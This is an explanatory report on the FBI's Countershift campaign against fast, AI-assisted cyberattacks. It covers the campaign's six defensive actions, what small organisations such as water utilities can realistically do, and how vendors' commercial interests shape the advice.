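The agreement between governments is weaker evidence than the number of alerts suggests, because the agencies share information and cite each other's publications. CISA's list of resources, for example, includes the Canadian and British advisories. The Swiss and Italian alerts are stronger evidence because both agencies report cases from their own countries.

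### The FBI's Countershift campaign

Countershift began on November 30, 2026 and runs for 90 days, until March 1. All 55 FBI field offices take part, with help from CISA and the National Security Agency. Constantin reports that anyone can join, from the largest companies to small businesses and county governments.

The campaign pairs six changes in attacks with six actions. The first action, defending "at machine speed", includes deciding in advance who can act, checking after a warning that every affected system has been protected, and quickly removing an attacker's access to a stolen account. According to gHale, the other five are to secure the keys that software uses, check updates before installing them, limit what AI tools can do, verify people's identities before giving them access, and keep essential services running through an attack.

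Only the first depends on attackers being fast. The rest would have made sense in 2021. Checking updates for malicious code is hard to reconcile with the advice to patch within hours, because an organisation that holds every update for a week gives agents a week to exploit the flaws those updates fix. Even if it tries each update on one server first, it still needs to be able to remove a harmful one quickly.

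The sixth action fills a gap in playbooks that assume recovery systems will survive an attack. Google reports that attackers systematically target backups, identity services and virtualisation (the software that runs many virtual computers on one machine) so that victims can't recover without paying. Attackers may also encrypt a recovery plan stored on the company's file server, so a printed copy is worth having.

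*FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the FBI also wants the campaign to bring faster contact with victims, many of whom get in touch only after an attack. An early report helps the next target more than the first victim, who is still dealing with the intruder. In return, Leatherman promises to warn others sooner. Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, gives a good test of that promise in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026). If the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, he wants the fourth to hear about it in time to act.

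The campaign's urgency rests partly on Microsoft's three-hour figure, which Leatherman repeated in his introductory video. Otto (2026) points out in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* that the FBI did not say how common that timetable was.

### What a small organisation can do

A rural hospital or water utility may have a handful of IT staff and nobody watching alerts overnight, Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens told Zurier. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, which in practice means paying at least five to cover holidays and illness. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, expects demand for experienced staff and their pay to rise sharply in the coming months. Small public bodies are unlikely to outbid other employers.

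A small organisation can do much of what the guidance advises during normal working hours, including taking old portals offline, turning on automatic updates for office computers, giving staff passkeys and deleting unused accounts. It often has an advantage here, because one person may know every system and can remove one without consulting a committee.

Thomas describes someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. The plant's operators can work this out beforehand in an afternoon by listing each connection between the office and the plant, what stops without it, how to run the plant by hand, and whom to phone. They should then try the plan once, since a pump that staff last ran by hand ten years ago may not behave as they remember.

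The FBI's advice to automate core containment is more useful to a utility with no security staff at night than to a bank, because otherwise nobody would respond to a night-time intrusion. A decoy key would automatically disable any account that used it, without anyone on duty. If it misfires, one employee can't log in until morning. The utility should leave its control systems out of the automatic rules and instead make sure that an intruder can't reach them from an office computer.

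A small team can't follow other parts of the advice without help, such as monitoring a separate SIEM or practising memory captures on every platform. It can hire a provider to watch its alerts, but the contract has to specify which actions the provider may take without asking. Otherwise the provider could detect an intrusion within minutes and then wait hours for permission to contain it. The provider also needs powerful access to every customer's systems, which makes it an attractive target, as ConnectWise was. Customers can reduce that risk by giving the provider only the rights it needs for containment.

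If ten utilities shared the cost of the five salaries, each would pay for half a person. Thomas and Eichenbaum both want the federal government to fund shared monitoring and regional response teams. Thomas adds that the responders should understand industrial systems. Countershift offers small organisations advice and a contact at the FBI for free, but it doesn't provide anyone to watch their alerts at night.

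### Advice from firms that sell the response

The web page with Google's guide also invites readers to contact Mandiant's consultants. In *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception*, Microsoft's Pulapaka (2026) uses ARTEX to present a product that turns a threat article into exposure checks, detections and a ranked list of fixes. Demand for incident responders is strong generally. In *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, Jones (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, which sells incident-response services, warned that security teams will need structural changes to handle the workload.

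The comments Zurier collected follow the same pattern. Roy Katmor, whose company Orchid Security sells identity software, wants federal money for defensive automation and standards for "continuous identity visibility". Darren Guccione of Keeper Security reasonably warns against vendors that pitch AI tools as a "silver bullet". He also recommends tighter control of passwords and privileged accounts, and Keeper sells products for both.

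Google profits from selling the experience of Mandiant's consultants, but that doesn't make the advice wrong. The consultants see more intrusions than almost any public agency. Kutscher also declined to describe 2025 as a year of breaches caused by AI, although a more alarming account would have been easier to sell. CISA lists Google's guide as a resource but states that it endorses no company or product.

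Vendors' commercial interest probably affects which advice gets the most attention. They earn little when a company switches off a forgotten portal, so they have little reason to write about it at length, but they can charge a yearly fee for automated response. The safest place to start is therefore with measures that both vendors and organizations with no financial stake recommend, such as stronger login and narrower permissions. For other measures, a buyer can ask what the recommended action would cost with tools the company already owns. Many EDR products can already isolate a machine automatically, and the company may only have to agree on when they should.
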